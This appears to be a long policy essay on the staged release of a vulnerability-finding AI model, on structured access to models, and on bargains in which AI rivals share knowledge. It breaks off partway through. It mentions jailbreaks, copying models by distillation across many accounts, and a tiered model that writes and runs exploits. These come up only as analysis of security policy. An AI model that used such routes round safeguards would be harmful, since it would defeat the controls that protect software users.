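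At that point Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. That forecast was too long for at least one rival. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released two weeks later, scored only 21.4 on a US government test of building attacks, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2. But its successor, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits that same summer. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a standing access scheme that also covers newer models.

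### Finding outran fixing

About 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their first month, according to Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the possible flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

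Repairs went much more slowly. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, according to the dashboard quoted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports less quickly. Low numbers were expected in May because most maintainers were still well within the usual 90 days, but little had changed by about September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger.

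| Open-source flaws of any severity | 22 May | About September |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard |

The two figures for September don't agree, and Garrity could not reconcile them. The model also seems to overstate severity. Of the flaws that both it and the maintainers rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Another 18 flaws had patches before Anthropic reported them, so the time spent checking those reports was partly wasted.

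Companies can fix flaws faster in their own code. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, which suggests that many defenders were limited more by a shortage of people who could repair the code than by a lack of access to the best model.

### What changed at the firms with access

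Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London measured the programme's effects in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* The data cover all 176,384 flaws with a standard public identifier that appeared between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in China's national database.

The study follows 13 firms with access: the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, none of which could use any of Anthropic's models. Mosk compares the six months before the launch with the six months after it, using the equation

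log(1 + N) = firm + month + β × access

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public that month. The firm term removes lasting differences, such as Microsoft's size, and the month term removes changes that affect everyone. What remains, β, is the extra growth at the firms with access. It comes to 0.784, which means that these firms disclosed about 2.2 times as many flaws as they otherwise would have, or 36 more per firm each month. With only 13 firms the estimate is imprecise, and anything from 1.4 to 3.4 times would fit the data. Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also excludes, changes almost nothing, because the nine in the sample had only ten flaws between them. A test that pretends the programme began a year earlier finds no effect.

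The number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The extra flaws also seem to be new discoveries, because the median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Firms clearing a backlog would have published flaws that had waited longer.

The firms' own teams went from about 4 published discoveries a month to 32, which is the clearest sign that the model helped. But outsiders' reports also rose, from 18 to 54 a month per firm, and account for about two-fifths of the raw increase. Most of that growth came from people with no credited discoveries in 2024, many of whom probably had access only to public AI tools.

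Established outside researchers behaved differently. Mosk followed 7,237 of them, many of whom earn bounties by reporting flaws to software companies. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, and were no more likely to stop work. The numbers are small. Even for the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the Glasswing firms' code, the drop was about one flaw per researcher every two years. Part of the drop may also continue a decline that began in 2025. If the shift is real, some of the benefit reached software whose makers didn't have the model.

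Repairs did not slow down for the flaws Mosk could track. Glasswing firms took no longer than before to repair flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that package Linux for users shipped their fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day. These findings are consistent with the complaints from open-source maintainers, because large companies have paid security staff, while many maintainers are volunteers.

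### Why a smaller share of flaws led to attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms. Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel.

| Change at Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
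|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | +119% | +40%, up to May only |
| Share exploited within one month | −0.9 points | −0.6 points, not significant |
| Share exploited within three months | −0.8 points, not significant | −1.2 points |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | −0.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Number exploited | Too few cases to estimate reliably | No significant change |

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit within a month can fall even if they exploit just as many flaws as before. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about five of those within a month. If attackers ignored all of the roughly 470 extra disclosures that the main estimate implies, the share would drop from 1.4% to 0.6%. The extra disclosures alone could therefore explain nearly all of the fall.

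The count supports this reading. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed flaws within three months, both before and after the launch. This is mildly good news, because disclosures also show attackers where to look, and the number of Glasswing flaws with published attack code rose by about two-thirds without a detectable increase in attacks. The data can rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall.

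If defenders are reaching flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-days (flaws that attackers were already using when they became public) should eventually fall, but it had not fallen by the end of the study. Mosk notes that attackers had probably prepared most of those zero-days before the launch, and that with only about four a month, even a large fall would be hard to see in half a year. Mosk calls the lower probability of exploitation "suggestive rather than established".

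### What the comparison leaves uncertain

Anthropic picked large firms with good security teams, which might have found more flaws in 2026 anyway. These firms showed no clear sign of pulling ahead before March, when some were already using Mythos Preview. However, Chinese firms had no access to any leading American model, while the Glasswing firms could also use Claude Opus 4.6 from February and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April. When Mosk allows for a separate change in February, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview drops from 119% to 63%. The lower figure may be too low, because the February change also includes the effect of partners' early use of Mythos Preview in March. The headline result is most safely read as an estimate of the effect of access to American frontier models, with Mythos Preview contributing the largest part.

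The check against large non-Chinese firms is meant to deal with this problem, because those firms could buy the same public models. It gives a smaller and less certain increase of 40%, partly because it has to stop in May, before the programme expanded. The comparison with Chinese firms shows increases of only about 27% and 68% in the first two months, so the two estimates roughly agree over the same period.

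The 26 firms also include Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic. Anthropic cites Cloudflare as a partner that had found 2,000 bugs by late May, so at least one firm in the comparison group had the model. If other firms in the group were unnamed partners, the programme's effect would look smaller than it was. Yet the public records that Mosk used contain no new Cloudflare flaws from April and May. A company that runs its own service can repair it without telling anyone, and counts of published flaws leave out those repairs.

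They also miss flaws that firms have found but not yet fixed. The partners found 10,000 serious flaws in one month, far more than the 470 extra disclosures, even allowing for the difference in coverage (about 50 organisations against 13). Repairs may have stayed as fast as before because firms kept most of the new work out of the queue that Mosk could see.

Since 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws to a government ministry within two days and barred researchers from sharing details abroad with anyone except the vendor. These rules lower the number of published flaws, but they would distort a comparison of growth rates only if China had tightened them around April. Public records show no sign of that, and Chinese disclosures rose from 157 a month to 193. The bigger weakness in the comparison is that five firms, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for two-thirds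 of the Chinese flaws, and these firms are hard to compare with Microsoft or Google. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also typically appears 175 days after disclosure, so the study has only eight Chinese cases within its three-month window.

Finally, no public record shows how many people installed the patches. A company that ignored them in June was as exposed in September as if nobody had found the flaws, and perhaps more exposed, because attackers could read about the flaws.

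### Was the head start used up?

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission. The timing fits the end of Anthropic's lead, since GLM 5.3 appeared in the summer, but it doesn't show that any particular model caused the attacks.

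But these attackers did not rely on the kind of flaw that Glasswing partners were looking for. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Its examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, which an AI agent can find in minutes. Fixing a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD does not protect a company that has left an access key online, so the increase in attacks is poor evidence that the head start failed.

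The evidence on newly disclosed flaws differs from the evidence on old mistakes. At the start of November, British officials said the surge in discoveries had not yet brought a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This agrees with Mosk's count, which covers attacks until late October.

Defenders differed in how much of the head start they used. Google's published flaws rose from 70 a month before the launch to 671 a month from June to September, so the company was plainly using the time. Open-source maintainers had hardly started, because about nine-tenths of the model's findings had not reached them after five months. Many of those findings will turn out to be minor or false, but an attacker with a comparable model can now look for the rest. Hospitals and small firms outside the programme had to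 wait for suppliers to release patches, and then had far more of them to install than usual.

### Who should have been first

UN Today objects that a private company decided who would get this protection, without a government mandate or international oversight. The choice also had commercial effects, because two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and several of their competitors were not included.

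Waiting for a public body to choose would have used up much of a lead that lasted only months. Anthropic consulted the US government before the June expansion, and its launch announcement suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. Its test of how many people an attack could harm is also sensible. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic followed the test, because they don't know who most of the 200 members are. Publishing the names might tell thieves where to find the model, but Anthropic could give the list and its reasons to an independent auditor.

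The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. This complaint is partly justified. Anthropic had good reason to hide unpatched flaws, and it published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove what it had known. But those fingerprints don't help anyone check its totals, and Garrity found that the totals conflict. Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. In government tests, Mythos Preview was well ahead at carrying out attacks, but that is a different skill from finding flaws.

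The other objection is that the programme widened a gap between countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that the June members were in countries friendly to the United States, including Japan, India, Germany and Australia. Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control and leaves open whether the excluded countries will respond by building their own defensive models. If they do, the programme will have sped up the race, although it was meant to make the race safer.

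There are reasonable arguments against giving the model to Chinese companies. It could help Chinese hackers, fixes in Windows and Linux protect Chinese users too, and Chinese firms had capable models of their own. But these reasons don't account for the Chinese products used in other countries. Attackers hijack large numbers of Chinese-made routers and cameras and use them as a network, so a flaw that a Chinese manufacturer fails to find can hurt people anywhere.

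A holder could report the flaw to such a manufacturer without sharing the model. China's two-day rule makes this risky, because the report could reach state hackers before a patch exists. Holders could reduce that risk by sending a tested patch with the report, and by starting with flaws that criminals already use, since reporting those reveals less.

### Measures for any staged release

The holder should decide before the release how to judge the results, because the numbers that are easiest to publish are often the least informative.

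| Measure | Less informative substitute | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws fixed, as a share of those confirmed | Flaws found | The holder and the recipients |
| Users who installed the fix before attackers had a comparable model | Patches published | Software makers, from update records |
| Number of flaws exploited, with zero-days counted separately | Share of flaws exploited | Security agencies and firms that track attacks |
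| Time until a rival matches the capability on the same test | The holder's forecast | Independent evaluators |
| The same outcomes for similar organisations without access | Growth among recipients | Outside researchers |

The last measure needs a fair comparison group, which Project Glasswing never had. A holder that admits recipients in batches can easily create one. With 150 organisations to add, Anthropic could have admitted the most critical ones first and the rest in random order, with a few weeks between batches. Researchers could then have compared similar organisations with and without the model, using confidential records of what each found, fixed and installed. The random order would also have given later recipients less reason to suspect favouritism.

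## Sharing a solution with rivals: use without possession, and knowledge for restraint

Members of Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview as a service, while Anthropic kept the model itself. The holder of a scarce solution can offer a rival the same arrangement. It can also permanently share some of its knowledge in return for the rival's promise not to pursue a dangerous line of work. A service is safer to offer because the holder can switch it off, but that also makes it a poor exchange for a promise that has to last for years.

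### Lending a system without handing it over

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that an AI model is both information and a tool. People can copy and inspect the model file, and they can also run it to do useful work. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers can let others use the model without revealing how to rebuild it.

Publishing only part of the information is a poor substitute, because people who know enough to use a dual-use technology well usually know enough to misuse it. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often gave offensive replies. Microsoft published the model without the code that produces text from it. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could run the whole chatbot.

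Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the system and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering the system or building their own version, because someone with a private copy can retrain it to remove the restrictions. Both work much better when the system runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can see what users do, change the rules and revoke access.

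In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic used this approach for hacking skills, letting vetted professionals use models that refuse fewer requests. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its ordinary models block most security work to limit what attackers can do with them.

The lightest check is a photograph of a government identity card, which Willison (2026) describes as the way into OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's best security tools required a further application. In April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic asks applicants about themselves, their organisation and their work, and requires them to confirm that they have certain security measures. Individual applicants can get only one of its three levels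 of access.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the limits differ by level of access. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a published flaw, which the user wanted in order to test a repair. The version for vetted users wrote the attack but would not run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a smaller group could use, ran it and broke into a test machine. OpenAI trained this model mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. Even vetted users are not supposed to get help with stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

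Logging lets a developer notice misuse that the limits failed to prevent. Anthropic required customers who used Fable 5, a model it released in June, to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). If the developer finds misuse in the logs, it can close the account or withdraw the capability from everyone.

### How structured access fails

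A user can copy a model by training a new one on its answers. Shevlane suggests limiting how many questions each user may ask, but copiers can spread their questions over many accounts, as they did in the distillation campaigns Anthropic documented. A cap of 100 exchanges per account would have forced those campaigns to open about 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000. That is a serious obstacle only if each account needs a different verified person, and such a low cap would also hamper honest customers.

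A code-breaking service would be much harder to copy if it returned only the decrypted message, though every answer would confirm that the code was broken.

Vetting can fail even when most of its decisions are right. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them criminals or spies, and the checks catch 95% of those but also turn away 10% of the honest applicants. Five bad users get in, along with 8,910 honest ones. If thieves take over one in 500 honest accounts each year, they gain access to about 18 more accounts a year. In this example, better account security would keep out more bad users than stricter identity checks. Since June, OpenAI has required users of its most permissive models to log in by methods that resist phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks people into giving up their passwords.

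Knowing who a user is doesn't show whose computer they are testing. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission to test them.

Users also depend on the goodwill of the holder and its government. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a jailbreak that had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

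Two weeks later, the government let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, OpenAI said only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on Anthropic, still without explaining them (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). A foreign bank that relied on the models for its security lost them overnight through no fault of its own.

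A rival state that sends its software to the holder's servers to be checked for flaws also shows the holder where those flaws are, so it would be unwise to send anything from a military network. Shevlane suggests a central organisation that hosts many developers' models and decides who may use them. A host in a neutral country might reassure a rival, but both sides would have to trust the host.

Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replies that giving everyone a copy would let people use the technology as they liked but would give them no say over how others used it. Sharing that power would require a regulator or an independent body to take part in decisions about access. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access suddenly and without an explanation. Published rules with a right of appeal would have made both problems less likely.

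### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager analyse what happens when a leader gives knowledge away permanently. In their model, two states compete for a breakthrough called transformative AI, and nobody knows how many smaller discoveries it will take. Each period has four stages:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
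3. If the leading state's new discovery turns out to be the breakthrough, the race ends. The winner benefits in every later period, and the loser pays a cost in every later period.
4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead may share as much of its knowledge as it likes.

The smaller discoveries are valuable too. The leader earns α in every period from a discovery that only it has, and each side earns α/2 from a discovery that both have.

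Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the terms, they race from then on. The leader can be sure of reaching the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

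### Why payments collapse when knowledge transfers can last

The leader could offer money instead, but then the gap widens with each discovery the leader makes. In the following invented example, the leader starts two discoveries ahead and makes one more each year.

| Year | Gap if the leader pays cash | Most the leader will pay that year | Value to the laggard of starting to race |
|---|---|---|---|
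| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

By year three the laggard can no longer race effectively, so the leader has no reason to pay. Knowing this, the laggard will race in year two, because a race is then worth 3 and the last payment is worth only 1. In year one, it can race immediately for 5, or take a payment of 1.5 and race a year later for a total of 4.5, so it races immediately.

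A single large payment at the start fails for another reason: the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

If the leader shares knowledge, the gap stays at two and the laggard could still race in any later year, so the leader has the same reason to keep sharing. If each year's knowledge is worth 1.5 to the laggard, four years of it are worth 6, more than the 5 it could get by racing. The bargain therefore suits a race in which small discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably years away. Cash can still work where discoveries are rare, because the laggard can expect many payments before it falls hopelessly behind, and in some of Stafford and Trager's cases only cash works.

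They also mention compensating a laggard with access through an online service. By the same reasoning, such access is closer to cash than to knowledge, because the laggard learns little that would help it resume the race. The leader can also cut off access once the gap is wide enough, so a holder that wants lasting restraint from a rival will probably have to give the rival something it can keep.

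### Why the gap can be too small or too large

If small discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, with or without a deal. If they are worth more, it may keep doing research no matter how far behind it is. A deal may then be possible only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

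In one example, the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard prefers its chance of winning if the gap is one, and the leader prefers to keep its discoveries if the gap is three or more.

In the example, research is worth doing even for a very distant laggard with no hope of winning. A discovery that both sides have gives each of them 0.45 a period, which is worth about 8.6 over time at the example's discount rate. A period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, so it brings the laggard 3.4 on average, against a loss of only 1.25, including the harm from accidents.

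The leader also gains about 8.6 by withholding one discovery from a very distant laggard, because it doesn't have to split the earnings. The accidents that the laggard would then cause do only about 2.7 of harm in all. Fear of losing the race is what makes sharing the better choice, and that fear fades as the gap grows.

Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier to reach. If the harm from losing the race were 1 a period instead of 4, the leader in this example would refuse to share at any gap.

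### What each side can hide

The laggard might accept the leader's discoveries and secretly continue its own research. In an extension of the model, using its own findings would expose the laggard, as would any accident. The laggard still gains from cheating in some cases, but not if the breakthrough is likely to take a long time or if accidents are frequent or severe. When cheating brings no gain, the deal can hold even though the leader can't inspect the laggard.

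Stafford and Trager suggest that large-scale cheating would be visible in hiring and purchases. But a laggard looking for a short algorithm may be able to find it with the staff and computers it already has, without any unusual hiring or purchases.

The leader can also cheat by hiding discoveries. If the laggard can't see what the leader has found, the two can agree on a fixed schedule, with one discovery due every few months. But an honest leader can miss a delivery through bad luck. Suppose the leader is two discoveries ahead, has a 40% chance of making another each month, and owes one every two months. There is about a 5% chance that it will have nothing left to hand over when the third delivery is due. The laggard can't tell bad luck from a broken promise, and under the model's rules the deal ends.

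Stafford and Trager's paper dates from July 2022 and is labelled "Preliminary". Its listing at the Centre for the Governance of AI names no journal, and the Goldilocks result relies partly on numerical calculations. The paper is good evidence that such bargains are possible, but not a sound basis for choosing the right gap in an actual race.

### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that many more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Today nine countries have them, although about 40 could build them. Stafford and Trager think the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is part of the reason more countries haven't, and they use it to test their model.

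By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that didn't have it. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that this would divide the world permanently in two. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within ten years. The superpowers began revising the text in 1967, and the final treaty of 1968 promised countries without nuclear weapons "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. In return, these countries accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

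This fits the Goldilocks effect fairly well, since the superpowers made concessions when several laggards had become hard to ignore. But the treaty offered the same help to countries that had no prospect of building a bomb, and some of the more capable ones also had an ally's nuclear protection. The historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty was a trade. By his account, the United States did not consider itself obliged to help states that renounced nuclear weapons, and it was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty.

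The more serious charge is that civilian help spread weapons knowledge. Several statistical studies, including work by Matthew Kroenig and Matthew Fuhrmann, suggest that states receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons and eventually get them. This may be partly because governments that already wanted a bomb had more reason to ask for help. Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a lively debate about whether the arrangement has done more harm than good.

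The conditions attached to the help seem to matter. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974 made the danger of civilian assistance widely known, most major suppliers refused to help countries that had not joined a non-proliferation agreement. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of help persuaded some states to join. A holder that shares its solution before negotiating conditions gives up this leverage.

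Enforcement is the part of the treaty least useful as a guide to rivalry between the United States and China. IAEA inspectors report to the agency's board, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains. The United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions, so a bargain between them would have to be self-enforcing, as it is in Stafford and Trager's model.

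Inspecting AI may also be harder. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), one common criticism of the nuclear comparison is that AI is intangible software. Inspections would also worry the more advanced side. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that in the nuclear negotiations, states with leading industries seemed especially worried that inspectors would learn their commercial secrets.

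### Missile shields and weapon locks

In 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to build a shield against nuclear missiles, and he later offered to share it with the Soviet Union. When he repeated the offer at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev refused to take it seriously, replying that the United States would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or machinery for dairies.

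Gorbachev's doubts were reasonable. Reagan promised to hand over the shield once it worked, but by then the United States would have had the least reason to keep the promise, and somebody else would probably have been president. The design might also have helped Soviet engineers find ways through the shield, so later American officials would have had a reason to withhold it. The United States would have lost little by sharing some ordinary technology first, and doing so would have made the larger promise easier to believe.

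The nuclear weapon locks that the United States shared with the Soviet Union were an easier case. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, so the United States had little to lose by sharing them. Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department official, described the idea in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it.

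Later American officials found it harder to share the locks themselves. After the attacks of September 2001, the government considered offering them to Pakistan. The New York Times reported in 2007 that government lawyers thought this would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that Pakistani officials feared a hidden switch that would let Americans disable Pakistan's weapons. Sharing only the general idea avoids the second problem, because the recipient can build the device itself.

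### Sharing benefits and sharing power

A leader shares benefits when it gives a rival something useful that barely changes the balance between them, such as money or new medicines. It shares power when the gift makes the rival significantly stronger relative to the leader, or gives the rival a say in what the leader does. These judgements apply the distinction to things that an AI leader could offer:

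| What the leader offers | Can the recipient use it after a quarrel? | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|
| Money or medical technology | Yes | Small, unless the amounts are enormous |
| Monitored use of an advanced model | No | Small |
| A copy of an older model | Yes | Depends on how far behind the recipient is |
| Computing power on the recipient's territory | Yes | Large |
| A vote on when the leader deploys new systems | No | Large while the leader respects it |

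Benefits may be enough for an ally, or for a small state that could never have built the technology. A major state that gives up its own advanced AI programme will probably want power, because it would otherwise depend on the leader's generosity just as the leader stopped needing its cooperation. Money also won't remove any fear it has of attack or domination.

Sharing power can also reduce the danger of preventive war, because a rival has less reason to attack if it expects to keep a reasonable position. But the leader has to give up some of the advantage it sought by leading, and domestic opponents will point this out. The leader can limit this loss by sharing only narrow tools, such as AI for defending networks, though such tools are rarely purely defensive.

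### A joint US-China laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose the most ambitious version of power-sharing. They think AI disarmament is unrealistic because both countries want the medicines and wealth that advanced models could bring. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a country that was ahead could instead give up its lead by sharing its best model with the other. But it might secretly build a better model and share an inferior one.

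They propose that the two governments fund the best AI laboratory in the world, perhaps by merging OpenAI with the Chinese company DeepSeek. The laboratory would produce one basic model and adapt it for each country. The countries would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a country that could run only a few copies would gain little from having the same model. Since it would gain nothing by hurrying, the laboratory could spend more time on safety.

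The proposal reduces the problem of secret work without removing it. Suppose the joint laboratory makes ten discoveries a year and one government's secret laboratory makes two more. That government has all twelve, so after two years it is four discoveries ahead. This lead is likely to be smaller than one it could gain in an open race, but it may matter if one of the four is a way to break codes. Goldstein and Salib's plan works only while the joint laboratory stays at the frontier, and a secret laboratory that can build on all the joint laboratory's results has a permanent head start.

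Keeping the joint laboratory ahead would also require controlling other developers. If OpenAI joined, Anthropic and Google would still be working on their own models, and the American government would have to slow them down or bring them in. Dividing computing power equally would be an especially large concession from the United States, which has much more of it than China.

The laboratory might also break up. Both countries would then leave with the same knowledge and similar computing power, and Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution in such close races. The founders would need to agree on what happens after a split, although planning for one might make each suspect the other of wanting it.

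ITER, an international project to develop fusion power whose members include the United States and China, is a modest precedent. According to *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022), the ITER treaty requires members to make scientific results widely available and gives them all equal rights to the intellectual property the project generates. But fusion power has not yet given anyone a military or commercial advantage, so ITER hasn't tested whether rivals would keep sharing a result that did. A joint laboratory that developed ways to verify compliance with AI agreements would be a closer match to ITER, and the two countries could try it without merging their best companies.

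### What a sharing agreement has to settle

Suppose one state is a year ahead in AI that finds and repairs software flaws, and both states fear AI systems that design their own successors without human involvement. They might agree on terms like these:

| Question | Possible term |
|---|---|
| What does the leader share? | Flaw-finding models once they are a year old, with instructions for running them safely |
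| What does the laggard give up? | Large projects in which AI systems design their successors without human approval |
| When does the leader share? | Every three months |
| How does the laggard check? | Its engineers test each delivery on agreed programs and compare it with the leader's past products |
| How does the leader check? | Inspectors see records of power use and large training runs |
| What ends the agreement? | Two missed deliveries in a row or a hidden training site, if talks fail within 60 days |

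Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share all its research up to a certain date, or reveal particular milestones on a schedule. A cut-off date is simpler because nobody has to judge how much each discovery is worth. But the leader could move its best work into a project that the agreement doesn't cover, so the agreement has to define the field broadly. It should also exclude some old knowledge, such as a year-old list of unrepaired flaws, which an attacker could still use.

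Small, regular deliveries limit what each side can lose. The leader can't take back a model after handing it over, but it can withhold the next one. The laggard risks only a few months of restraint before it finds out whether the leader is keeping its word.

The ban should cover only activities that inspectors could realistically detect. A promise never to look for a short algorithm would mainly restrain the side that kept it. Large training projects leave more evidence, such as power records, which inspectors can examine without reading a company's code.

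Ending the deal after a single violation, as the players do in the model, would be too harsh when a missed delivery may be bad luck. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a graduated response for AI, based loosely on the IAEA's. In the example above, the leader could make up for one missed delivery with an extra one later. If it missed a second, the laggard could restart some of its research. A hidden training site is harder to excuse, so deliveries could stop as soon as one is discovered, while the two sides talk.

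The agreement also has to let the laggard keep enough researchers and computing power to resume the race, because otherwise the leader could stop sharing without risking one. This capacity also makes secret cheating easier, and the leader will be tempted to insist that the laggard dismantle its programme first.

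## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

A leader that shares its discoveries with one rival can stop sharing if the rival breaks the agreement. Publication reaches everyone and is irreversible. But whoever holds a solution can publish parts of it and withhold the rest, for example by announcing that a code is weak without explaining how to break it.

### Which kinds of openness tighten a race

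In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short run. Over the longer run, he worried that open code and open science would keep competitors close just when somebody was about to build very advanced AI. He feared that nobody could win such a close race while using a safety method that took extra time or reduced performance.

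He was less sure about capabilities. Revealing what a system can do shows rivals that such a system is possible and how close they are, even if it doesn't explain how to build one. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, this news alarms states if it shows they are close and calms them if it shows they are far apart.

Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in both the short and the long run. A safety technique protects people whoever wins the race. If a laboratory states its goals and its rivals believe it, they have less to fear from its victory. In the model Bostrom developed with Armstrong and Shulman, this amounts to lowering enmity. However, a control method can also make a system more useful, and any laboratory can easily claim good intentions.

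He also argued that openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the power and wealth from advanced AI for itself, a benefit that the race models leave out. A holder that shares nothing to keep its lead may be able to be more cautious, but everyone else then has to trust it.

### Whether publication helps defenders or attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) offer a test for dual-use results. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and can use it. For defenders, they ask whether knowing about the problem leads to a solution, how well that solution works, and how easily it spreads to the people who need it.

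Software flaws often pass this test because the maker can usually write a patch that removes the flaw completely and send it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume the same of their own work. If a model writes convincing fake messages, the weak point is human trust, which an update can't fix.

Some flaws are slow to fix even though the remedy is simple. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to make a master key for a whole building from one ordinary key and its lock. The owners of vulnerable buildings had to replace their locks.

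An invented example shows how much the speed of repair matters. Suppose attackers who haven't been told about a flaw find it at a rate of 0.05 a month, and the vulnerable product stays in use for 60 months if nobody fixes it. The table gives the expected number of months in which attackers know about the flaw and defenders haven't finished fixing it.

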